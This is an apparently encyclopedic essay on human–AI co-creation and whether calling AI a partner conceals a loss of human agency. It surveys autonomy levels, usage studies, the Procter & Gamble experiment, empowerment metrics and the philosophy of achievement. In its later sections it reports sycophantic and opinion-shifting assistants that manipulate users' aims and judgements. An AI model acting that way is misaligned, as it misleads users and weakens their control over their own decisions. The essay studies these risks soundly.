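# Humans as co-creators with AI, and whether collaboration hides a loss of human agency

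## What co-creation with AI means and how agency can be lost

Human–AI co-creation is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both shape the result, however they divide the work. The result can be a short story, a building, a computer program, a research paper or a hiring decision. Software companies often sell these systems as partners or "copilots", and researchers who study them call them collaborators and co-creators.

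People disagree about how co-creating with AI affects human agency. Some think it expands agency because people can do things they couldn't do before. Others think taking part keeps life meaningful even when the machine is better at the task. Critics reply that the word "partnership" can hide dependence and a loss of control. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of different writers using "agency" to mean a feeling, a causal role, a skill or a power.

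### From symbiosis to copilots

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared it to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which are very different organisms but cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer would do the routine work between decisions. His evidence was modest and came from logging his own working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a comparable form. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he had chosen problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He feared this was typical. If it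 is, a computer that takes over the clerical work also gives people a wider choice of problems.

Licklider did not expect symbiosis between humans and computers to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves until 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", so even that role might not be permanent.

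He also described some large computer-centred control systems that he refused to call symbiotic. The remaining operators mainly handled the functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". They still contributed something, but the limits of automation determined what they did.

Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as she needs to, and solve it. He pictured an architect at a screen, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect tries out layouts and moves walls, while the computer redraws the hillside, looks up catalogue data and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Because Engelbart's definition includes understanding, a person who receives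 a better solution but understands it less well has gained only part of what he meant. But he was analysing the trained person together with her tools, language and methods, whereas much of the present worry is about what she could still do without the tools.

The word "copilot" suggests a role like that of Engelbart's clerk. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) place copilots at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the user does the long-range planning and the software stays in the background until she calls on it. They put Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, one level higher, where the user and agent divide the planning and the tasks.

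### Tool, assistant, collaborator, co-creator

Role names such as "consultant" mean little unless the reader knows who leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists one scale on which the AI is the consultant and plays a substantive part only when a person invokes it. On another scale it lists, the *user* is the consultant, and the agent takes the initiative in planning and carrying out the work over long periods.

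We can distinguish the roles better by asking who sets the aim, who produces the material, who selects among the versions, and who can stop the work.

| The system is a | Who sets the aim | Who produces | Who selects | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool | the person | the person, by operating it | the person | the person |
| assistant | the person | the system, on request | the person | the person |
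| collaborator | both, by negotiation | both | both, though the person can override | the person, who can take over |
| co-creator | open | both shape the result | open | open |

"Co-creator" is the loosest of these words. It implies that some of the system's choices show in the result but leaves the other questions unanswered. *I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit* (2026), a study of AI in hands-on making, describes co-creation as a range from reactive tools under close human control to active generators, with roles that may shift during a single piece of work.

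A more capable model does not by itself move a system down the table. Feng and his co-authors take one request, to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the design while keeping the model and tools the same. At their collaborator level, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, does the data analysis herself and can take over the agent's work at any moment. One level up, as a consultant, she can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may be unable to take over or edit the output freely. She can therefore lose part of her control while still giving advice. At the next two levels, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes them, the agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk needs approval, and an observer can only monitor.

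The main research review of agency in co-creation suggests that about half of the systems in the academic literature wait for the user. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, read 134 papers from leading venues in human–computer interaction and classified the 106 systems described in enough detail. They labelled 18 passive, 34 reactive, 12 semi-active, 9 proactive and 33 co-operative. These counts are rough because the review gives two very different definitions of passive systems, first as those that act only when the user invokes them and later as those with a subtle influence on people. Its search ended in August 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks alone came into wide use.

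A newer and much larger study covers everyday use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the chat site of the AI company Anthropic. It used a five-level scale of human agency from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which runs from the AI acting alone to complete human control, with "equal partnership" in the middle. The human led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of conversations. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 per cent, and that share rose to 58.7 per cent for slide decks.

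Anthropic supplied the data and a language model assigned the labels. The sample also leaves out the company's agent products, where people would probably step back most. And "the human leads" can describe quite loose leadership. In 41 per cent of conversations, the user asked for the whole output at once, which received the lowest score for breaking up the task, and most users gave vague, high-level goals. Shao and her co-authors take this as a sign that users think in terms of delegating the work rather than managing each step.

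### Four things "agency" can mean

Researchers have used the word "agency" loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human–computer interaction from 1990 to 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. Some researchers meant the experience of being in control, others meant actually having it, and few distinguished the two. Some meant carrying out an action, while others meant deciding on it.

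Four senses of agency matter in the dispute about partnership. *Felt agency* is a person's sense of being the author of an action or a piece of work. *Contribution* is the difference the person makes to the result. *Capacity* is their ability to do the work, or to judge it, without the AI. *Authority* is the power to refuse, redirect or stop the work, and to have that decision take effect.

People can feel more agency over an action without contributing more to it. Bennett and colleagues describe two studies in which electrical stimulation of the muscles triggered a person's response to an event before she could respond herself. She felt more agency when the experimenters delayed the pulse slightly, even though it still came before her own reaction and the machine moved the muscle in both conditions.

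Something similar seems to happen in creative work, although it is less tidy. Sun, Fernandez Cruz and Kim (2025) interviewed 18 creative professionals for *Tools or teammates?* and concluded that whether they saw the system as a simple tool or a collaborative partner influenced the perceptions underlying their sense of agency. If so, changing the label could change people's sense of agency without changing who does what, although interviews cannot establish that.

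Users' feelings of agency, control, ownership and authorship can also differ from one another. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a media generator that shows its assumptions and asks clarifying questions before it produces anything. Users then rated their experience on a five-point scale, with 3 for "no change". The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant, after picking from options at every step, no longer knew whether the product was what they had originally wanted. The study proves very little, because it had only eight participants, all from Wang and Pushkarna's own institution, and no comparison group. But it does show why a survey with a single question about "agency" could get a positive result even if half the users felt the product wasn't theirs.

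Zhang and colleagues define agency as both the intentional initiation of action and the subjective experience of directing outcomes. Combining these senses in one definition makes it impossible to state the worry that people might still feel they are directing outcomes when they no longer are.

A person can contribute to a result by improving it against a fixed aim, which is *added quality*, or by deciding what it aims at, which is *direction*. Her input adds quality if the result would have been worse without it, given the same aim. It gives direction if the work would otherwise have aimed at something else. A proofreader who catches a wrong figure adds quality but gives no direction. A client who asks for a library instead of a car park gives direction, even if all her further suggestions make the library worse. Arguments from centaur chess, in which human players compete with the help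 of chess engines, are about added quality, because the rules of chess fix the aim.

Licklider saw a difficulty with such tests. Suppose a person and a computer both recall the same precedents, and the computer then suggests the course of action she already favoured intuitively. Removing either one would not change the decision. By the removal test she contributed nothing, although she did all the thinking. Her capacity is intact, which is a reason to assess capacity separately.

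### One transport plan, written three ways

Suppose a town council asks an official for a ten-year transport plan. She has an AI system that can read the traffic counts, model routes and write the document, and her name will go on the cover however she uses it.

She might direct the system while it writes every sentence. She decides that the plan should serve residents who have no car, even if drivers lose some time. She sets a budget, rejects two route maps and asks for a third. Her direction is large, since without her the plan would probably have had a different aim. Her added quality is uncertain, because a traffic engineer who scored the maps against that aim might prefer one she rejected. She very likely feels like the author, and she keeps her authority as long as the plan cannot go ahead without her approval. The effect on her capacity is harder to judge. She could never model a bus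 network by hand, so she has lost nothing there. But if she stops reading the assumptions behind the maps, then after several such plans she may no longer be able to tell a good map from a bad one.

She might instead edit a draft. She types one line asking for a transport plan and receives sixty polished pages. Her request didn't say what the plan should aim for, so the system chose a common default, shorter average car journeys. She spends three days catching a bus route that crosses a closed bridge, correcting the population figures and rewriting the introduction in her own voice. She may well feel more like the author than she would have as director. She has clearly improved the plan, since the bridge error alone would have embarrassed the council, but she has done little to direct it. Wang and Pushkarna call the mechanism anchoring. Once a person sees a draft that looks finished, their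 thinking centres on it, and they react to it when they might have authored something themselves. She can still discard the draft, but each day of polishing makes that less likely.

Or she might only approve a finished plan that the system sends her. Her role then depends on details that the plan's cover does not show. In one town, she has a week to read the plan, she understands it, and the last time she sent one back, the council got a different plan. She changes nothing this time, so she contributes almost nothing, but she has real authority. In another town, the committee meets in two hours, nobody has time to write an alternative, and if she refuses, the same plan comes back with a new date. She contributes nothing there and has no real authority.

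The hurried official's role is an example of *nominal participation*, in which someone keeps the title of author, partner or overseer although their contribution or authority has become negligible. She is both a nominal author and a nominal overseer. Her counterpart with a week to spare is also a nominal author but a genuine overseer, so there would be little to object to if the cover said "approved by" her.

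### When a loss counts as concealed

A loss of agency is concealed when a person's sense of agency or her title stays the same while her contribution, capacity or authority falls. Claiming such a loss requires evidence of both what stayed the same and what fell, and the fall must be measured against a baseline, such as what the same official did before the system arrived. An official who tells the council "the machine wrote it and I could not check it" has lost a great deal of agency, but the loss isn't concealed because she has disclosed it.

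If she still feels like the author, she may not notice the loss of agency herself. If she has only kept the title, she may know what has happened while the council and the residents do not. Organisations sometimes find the second situation useful. Bennett and colleagues found cases in which an organisation gave users a "voice" and exploited the appearance of inclusion to legitimise goals it already had.

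This claim concerns a particular person and kind of work. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as all three come to depend on them less. It also differs from situational disempowerment, in which a person's own beliefs, value judgements or actions go wrong.

Officials signed other people's work long before AI. If a consultancy had written the same sixty pages, the official would have depended on its engineers and could not have reproduced their modelling, but few people would say that she had lost her agency. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, explain why. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a person acts intentionally when she knows what she is doing and why, without having to observe herself. A sailor who hauls a line in a storm may not know the captain's plan,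 but he still acts intentionally, because he can refer the question "why?" to someone aboard who knows the answer, and his hauling makes sense as part of what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney call this "epistemic deferment".

Zhang and Varshney argue that an AI system cannot take the captain's place. In their view, it has no consciousness, so there is no one to give reasons, and any explanation it produces only simulates giving them. An illustrator who has to explain the shading on a robot's arm can only answer that the AI rendered it that way.

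This argument seems to prove less about the transport plan than its proponents want. It assumes that one can defer only to a conscious partner, and an official who relies on a printed table of accident rates is not deferring to anyone in the room either. Proponents could fairly answer that people compiled the table and can be held to it. But that makes consciousness matter less than the practical question of whether anybody can account for the plan when a resident asks why the bus no longer stops in her street. With a consultancy, the official can call in the engineer, go through the assumptions and hold the firm to its contract. The official can question an AI system too, and it will produce an answer. People can investigate whether that answer gives the real grounds for the route without first settling whether the system is conscious.

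So depending on AI does not by itself prove that an official has lost agency. A critic has to show that her contribution, capacity or authority is less than it would have been if competent human experts had done the same work. Working with human experts doesn't guarantee agency either. Officials sometimes sign consultants' reports without reading them, and that approval is no less nominal because a person wrote the report.

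## The case that partnership gives people more power

Competent help can increase an official's agency as well as preserve it. With an AI system, the official with the transport plan can compare twenty bus networks in an afternoon, and a town that could not afford a consultancy can still have a plan for residents without cars. Optimists about AI generalise from cases like hers. They argue that people supply the aims and AI gives them more ways to pursue those aims, so people achieve more of what they themselves want.

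Partnership can also give people more choice of aims, because they can take on problems that clerical work had put out of reach, as it had for Licklider. The argument requires that people pursue their own aims and control the new tools, but they don't have to do most of the work or be better than the machine at any of it.

### From the car to the copilot

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, is one of the best-known proponents of this view. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato (2025) argue that AI can help people keep control of their lives and plot their own destinies. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Hoffman said that the common fears about AI, from killer robots to lost jobs and lost privacy, all stem from a worry about human agency. He compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as the printing press, the power loom and the car. eWeek quotes him as saying that cars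 gave individuals "new superpowers of physical mobility", and he expects AI to do something similar for the mind. He uses "superagency" to describe what happens when enough people have such powers and the benefits spread. For example, a patient who never learned to drive still benefits from the car if her doctor can reach her in one.

The comparison supports the second step of the argument better than the first. A driver picks the destination, whereas an AI system asked for a transport plan with no stated aim will supply the aim itself. The history of the car is also more mixed than Hoffman suggests. As towns spread out to suit drivers, people without cars could reach fewer shops and jobs on foot, which is part of the reason the official has to write a transport plan. Hoffman also has money at stake. Next Big Idea Club's *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, which introduces an excerpt from the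 book, lists him as an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion with less enthusiasm. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They prefer to discuss power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence, and they compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working unaided. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that our mastery of tools is what makes human intelligence special, and that AI is one of those tools, so advances in AI will often make people more able.

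*AI as Normal Technology* expects human work to move towards specifying what AI systems should do and controlling how they do it. Narayanan's slides of the same title compare this shift to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over manual tasks and more of the work became running and monitoring the machines. Control here does not mean that a person approves every action. The paper argues that requiring such approval would lose most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

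On this account, people go from adding quality to setting direction. The official writes fewer sentences and spends more of her time deciding what the plan is for. That would increase the agency of anyone who gets such a job. But Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the work that remains leaves open how many people will have it and what they will be able to demand for it.

AI companies now make the case in similar terms. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic reasons that people who can build more of what they have imagined are often better able to direct their own lives. It calls Claude an "AI collaborator" but concedes that the word can suggest more shared ownership than Claude generally has. This caveat fits the optimists' argument, which is strongest if the AI has no stake in the result.

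### Brynjolfsson's condition

In "The Turing Trap" (*Dædalus*, 2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the benefit depends on what kind of AI people build. He distinguishes AI that imitates what people already do from AI that lets them do things they could not do before. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every task the ancient Greeks performed, he writes, they would have had a great deal of leisure, but their living standards would have stayed at ancient Greek levels, because most of the improvement since then came from goods and services that nobody in Greece was producing.

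Brynjolfsson's main concern is bargaining power. If a machine can replace a worker, her employer no longer needs her, and she comes to depend on whoever controls the machine. If the machine complements her, her employer still needs her, so she can insist on a share of the value. The "trap" is that technologists, executives and policymakers all have stronger incentives to replace people than to complement them, even where complementing them would create more value.

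Under his condition, an optimist has to show more than an increase in output, because either kind of AI could produce one. Suppose the council's transport plans get better and cheaper every year. If that happens because the official can now test ideas she could never have tested before, she has gained power. If the council could get the same plans by typing the request itself, she has lost power even though the town has gained, and even if she enjoyed the collaboration. So "people realise more of their aims" may be true on average but false of the person doing the work.

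### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Some of the better evidence that AI expands what workers can do comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 791 employees. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day online developing a solution to a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or new packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the quality of each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

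| Who did the work | Solutions | Quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Share in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| one person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI raised the person's score by 0.37 standard deviations, or about 9.6 per cent. Employees who rarely worked on new products, working alone with AI, reached the level of teams that included someone who did such work regularly.

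The results for pairs are less certain. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the most solutions in the top tenth, clearly more than people working alone, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI users' ideas scored higher even before anyone had written a full proposal, which suggests that the evaluators weren't simply rewarding longer documents. They also found that length and quality were unrelated among participants without AI, but this is weaker evidence because those participants wrote the shorter texts.

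AI probably did let these employees do more, at least for a day. The experiment provides much less evidence about their agency, including whether the work served their own aims. Procter & Gamble chose the problems, the evaluators judged the solutions by criteria the company uses, and its managers would decide what to do with the winners. An employee who produced a better razor achieved the company's aim, which may or may not have been her own.

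The experiment also had no condition in which the AI worked alone. It therefore shows *augmentation*, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, but it cannot show *synergy*, in which the pair also beats the AI alone. A meta-analysis of experiments that did make this comparison found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Many of the experiment's participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their submissions, while others kept none. Those who kept most of the sentences may still have put their expertise into the prompts, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

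One clue about judgement comes from how each person or pair, after coming up with five ideas, picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for participants with AI and 20 per cent for a random pick. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's tendency to affirm may have dulled people's critical sense, or that people had not absorbed ideas they only half produced. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because the five they chose from were better, but they were apparently a little worse at selecting, which is one of the parts of the work that optimists expect people to keep.

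The change in professional differences is also hard to interpret. Without AI, commercial staff leaned towards commercial ideas and researchers towards technical ones, but with AI the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Perhaps AI expanded people's agency, for example by letting a chemist who had always wanted to think about customers finally do so. Or perhaps it pulled everybody towards the same middle, and they lost direction. The two groups' ideas would converge in either case, though the solutions people wrote with AI did resemble one another more closely in meaning, which fits the second explanation.

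Participants who used AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task than those who worked alone without it. They were also 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to reach the top tenth. Nobody asked them whether they felt they had authored their solution, and a single day is too short to measure changes in their skills. Four of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which had given money to the Harvard institute where several others are based.

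### Measuring power in bits

Researchers who want AI to increase human power need a way to measure it without first finding out what each person wants. One candidate is *empowerment* in a technical sense, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use it as the starting point for training assistants. Write A for the person's action and S′ for the state that results. Then

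empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′).

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which action the person will take. H(A | S′) is the uncertainty that remains once the result, S′, is known. The difference between them is the *mutual information*, or how much the result reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(A) that the person could use to choose her actions.

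Suppose the official can give eight different instructions and each reliably produces a different plan. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, the uncertainty about her choice before the plan appears is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Anyone who sees the plan can work out which instruction she gave, so no uncertainty remains and her empowerment is 3 bits, the maximum for eight options. If the system accepts all eight instructions but only ever produces two plans, her empowerment is 1 bit.

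An official who can only accept or reject a finished plan has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, and she has the full bit only if her refusal reliably stops the plan. If the same plan comes back with a new date whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If a refusal works half the time, her empowerment is about 0.32 bits, which she reaches by refusing two plans in five.

The definition takes the maximum because people can have power without using it. The official who has a week to read the plan and understands it, for example, might approve every plan because every plan has been good. Her choices would then be completely predictable, so the mutual information for her actual behaviour would be zero. Her empowerment would still be 1 bit, because she could have refused and the refusal would have worked. Empowerment therefore comes closest to authority as the term is used here, and it can be high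 for someone who contributes almost nothing.

Accepting or rejecting an AI system's plans looks less restrictive if a user can do it repeatedly. If each new proposal depends on the user's previous answer, three rounds can lead to eight different plans, or 3 bits of choice. But the system still determines which plans the user sees, so the user can't choose one it never proposes.

### Assistants that stop at the decision

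Ellis and colleagues wanted a coding assistant that would write the obvious part and stop when a real decision came up, without having to ask the programmer what she was trying to build. They were responding to an annoyance many programmers will recognise, in which the programmer accepts a large block of suggested code and then spends her time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

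One method for training a coding assistant cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model estimates how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total likelihood stays above a chosen threshold, and trains the assistant to write exactly that much and stop. The assistant learns to finish the predictable stretch and hand control back where the program could go several ways.

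Predictability limits empowerment, because the mutual information between the programmer's next word and the future program cannot exceed the uncertainty of the next word itself. If the word was easy to guess, typing it gave her almost no influence over the program, so she loses little when a machine types it for her.

The inequality implies that a predictable word carries little influence, but not that an unpredictable word carries much. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. "Predictable" also means predictable to a language model, which has learned what people usually write. Most transport plans probably aim at shorter car journeys, so an assistant trained this way on transport plans might treat that aim as boilerplate and fill it in, even though the aim is what the official should most want to decide herself.

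Computing the maximum over all of a person's possible choices is also very hard, so Ellis and colleagues use a variant based on how she actually behaves. This is practical, but it changes what they are measuring, because the variant doesn't count power she has but doesn't use.

They first tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant trained more conventionally. No humans took part at this stage, and the programs in the training set also came from the model that played the programmer.

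They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first without help for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant was the same underlying model without the special training, and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other's, and afterwards deleted less of what they had accepted. Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be a chance result.

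Ellis and colleagues credit the training objective for the preference, but a simpler explanation is that the trained assistant interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were roughly half as long, so people might have liked any quieter assistant. The study also did not test whether participants could do more of what they wanted, because everyone had a set problem with fixed tests for the right answer. It is a promising demonstration that developers can train an assistant to leave decisions alone, but it is still unknown whether the assistant leaves people the decisions they care about.

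### Reachable outcomes and valued outcomes

Even a perfect calculation of empowerment would count the outcomes a person can reach without accounting for which ones she values. Suppose one system lets the official choose among eight typefaces for the cover, and another lets her choose between a plan for bus passengers and a plan for drivers. Almost any official would rather choose the plan, even though that choice counts as 1 bit of empowerment and the choice of typeface counts as 3.

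In the opposite case, a system correctly predicts that she wants the plan for bus passengers and produces it whatever she types. By the three-step argument this is a success, because she gets what she wants, but her empowerment is zero by the formal measure because nothing she types changes the result. Optimists tend to treat getting what you want and being able to determine what happens as one benefit, but the example shows that a designer may have to trade one for the other.

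She also needs to know what each action leads to. Eight unlabelled buttons that reliably produce eight different plans still give her 3 bits, but she can only choose among them at random. To use that power, she must be able to predict the plans, or at least judge them when they arrive. The measure can stay constant while her ability to do this declines.

One fix is to measure how well a person could achieve a range of goals she might have. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, mentions a measure of this kind, called "power", alongside empowerment. A choice of typefaces would then count for little, unless many of the possible goals involved typography. The benchmark also tests whether an assistant guides a student towards an answer without giving it away, on the reasoning that learning adds to her ability to shape the future. An assistant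 that simply gives her the answer might score better on what she can achieve in the short term.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also builds on possible goals. It avoids learning what people currently want because preferences change and nobody can reliably infer them from behavior. This seems wise, but somebody still has to decide which possible goals to include and how to weight them. If the designers leave out the goal of serving residents without cars, their system can report that it has increased the official's power while making it harder for the official to get a plan that serves those residents.

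### When the assistant shapes the aim

All of this assumes that the aims are the person's own. Shao and her co-authors found that most users state vague, high-level goals, so the system often has to decide what the work is for. An assistant can also change an aim someone already has. In co-writing experiments, a biased assistant has shifted writers' own opinions.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that risked situational disempowerment. In some, the assistant passed definitive moral judgement on people in the user's life. In others, it scripted entire personal messages on value-laden matters, which users appear to have sent word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. The findings concern only potential disempowerment, because the researchers classified the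 conversations and did not measure whether anyone's values changed.

The objection threatens the whole argument because it shows that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. If an assistant talks the official into caring about car journeys and then shortens them, she achieves her aim, so by the three steps her power has increased.

An optimist can fairly answer that nobody forms aims alone. A good engineer might also have changed the official's mind about the buses, and we would usually call that learning from a colleague. On this view, influence on her aims is a loss of agency only if she could not examine and reject it. This seems right, so an aim can still be hers after a machine has affected it. But it doesn't show that users do examine what they receive, and people who send a scripted message word for word may not have.

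Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many points at which to change the outcome. If assistants flatter people into bad judgements, developers can redesign them, and employers and schools can use them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the harmful effects of this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, surprised most observers, and they want institutions that can react quickly to problems they fail to predict. But somebody has to notice a problem before institutions can react to it, and user ratings may mislead a company that relies on them because, according to Sharma and colleagues, users prefer the conversations that should worry the company.

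Ellis and colleagues warn that optimising an assistant for human preferences can lead to manipulation, so they would remove that signal from training. Their own assistant learns from existing text without anyone's approval, which takes away one incentive to please people at their expense. But this doesn't directly protect people's aims, because formal empowerment doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If an assistant persuades an official to care only about car journeys, she can still order any of the eight plans, so she keeps her 3 bits of empowerment even though she never uses that range of choice.

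To defend the first step, optimists need evidence about the aims themselves. The official could write down what the plan should achieve before she sees any draft, then compare that with the plan she signs. If the two differ and she can explain why she changed her mind, the assistant may well have helped her to think. If she hadn't noticed the difference, it's hard to say that the aim she realised was her own.

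## The case that taking part has value in itself

An official may see her own aim in the transport plan and still feel that she missed something because an AI system did all the work. The optimists judge a partnership by how much more of what people want it helps them achieve. Others think people also want to do the work themselves, so taking part can make a life more meaningful even if the AI would do the job better alone. Similarly, few people would say that a climber wasted her day by walking to a summit she could have reached sooner and more safely by cable car.

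This view appeals to three goods. Achievement takes effort, skill and a real part in causing the result. Understanding comes from working something out oneself. Belonging comes from a shared project, such as a choir or a town's plan for its own streets. A person can have one of these without the others. A student who works through the proof of an old theorem understands it better but adds nothing to mathematics. A singer in a choir of two hundred belongs to the performance even if the audience can't tell whether she is singing.

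### How automation removes achievement

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have examined what automation does to achievement at work. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, whether the person caused it other than by luck, how much she committed to it, and whether she acted voluntarily. A lottery winner caused her own wealth by buying the ticket, but it isn't an achievement because she won by luck. Commitment can include years of training, so a professional runner may achieve more than an amateur who suffers more in the same race. Arbitrary difficulty, such as typing a plan with one finger, doesn't make an achievement greater.

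Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens everything on this list except voluntariness. A worker replaced by a machine loses the achievement along with the job, but one who keeps her job may also lose much of the achievement. She may now maintain the machine that makes the product, or follow its instructions, like a warehouse worker who walks a route planned by software. Her contribution is then less valuable and takes less skill, and the result depends less on what she does. She may still work very hard. Drivers for ride-hailing apps, for example, can work long hours, but Danaher and Nyholm think that more effort on a less valuable task doesn't make up for the loss.

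They call this loss an "achievement gap", meaning that something good happens and nobody has clearly earned the praise. It is the counterpart of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

People who direct the machines lose least, which is encouraging if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that human work will move toward that role. But directors can lose something too. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with moves that surprised its designers. They had supervised the program but hadn't found the moves themselves. Lee retired three years later, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

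*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but argues that the talk of "gaps" is far less worrying because it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. For instance, automation could end some achievements without leaving people with fewer overall. It almost certainly does end some, but to show an overall loss, one would also have to count the new ones, such as building AlphaGo, or an official designing a good bus network for the first time because they can now model one. Danaher and Nyholm have a better argument, which is that creative and supervisory work will go mostly to a small elite. If they are right, the people who gain new achievements would not be the people who lost the old ones.

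Their remedies include leaving workers a creative part of the job, such as carving designs on machine-made furniture, and crediting the whole team. They admit that praise for the team may sound hollow to someone whose own part has become marginal. A sense of belonging does not seem to easily make up for the loss of personal achievement.

### The climber and the researcher

The climber who refuses the cable car differs from the official who types with one finger, though both make a task harder than it needs to be. Bernard Suits gave the standard explanation in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue that defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as standing on a summit. She accepts rules that forbid some efficient ways of reaching it because those rules make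 the activity possible. The climb depends on the rule against taking the cable car, but the council can have its transport plan however the official types.

Suppose a researcher is looking for a drug for a childhood disease. Her AI partner would find one in a month working alone, but would need three months if it kept stopping to let her design the experiments. If she insists on taking part, sick children wait two more months so that she can have more meaningful work, whereas the climber's slower route does almost no harm to other people. The researcher also started the work for the sake of the drug, so if she treats the search as a game, she gives up her own reason for doing it.

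She is in a better position if her part delays nobody. Suppose her experiment finds the drug on Monday, and the AI, working separately, would have found it on Tuesday. By the removal test she contributed almost nothing, because without her the children would have waited only one more day. But she did find the drug, and when a lifeguard pulls a swimmer out of the sea while a second lifeguard stands ready to dive, nobody tells the first that her rescue meant nothing. So a person can achieve something by doing her part even if she knows it was unnecessary.

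The comparison fails if the AI has to hold back. If the second lifeguard could reach the swimmer sooner but waits so that her colleague can go instead, she is staging the rescue and leaving the swimmer in danger for longer. A researcher who learned that her partner could have finished two months earlier but had slowed down for her benefit would probably feel humiliated. Experiments suggest that people can also find their next task duller after AI has helped with the last one, but the problem with holding back would remain even if the researcher enjoyed all of the work.

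Understanding is easier for a researcher to preserve than achievement, because it depends only on her own activity. She can let the AI finish and then spend two months working out why the drug is effective. To achieve something, she must have some influence on the result, even if the result would have come about without her. Neither would be enough for many researchers, because they wanted to be needed.

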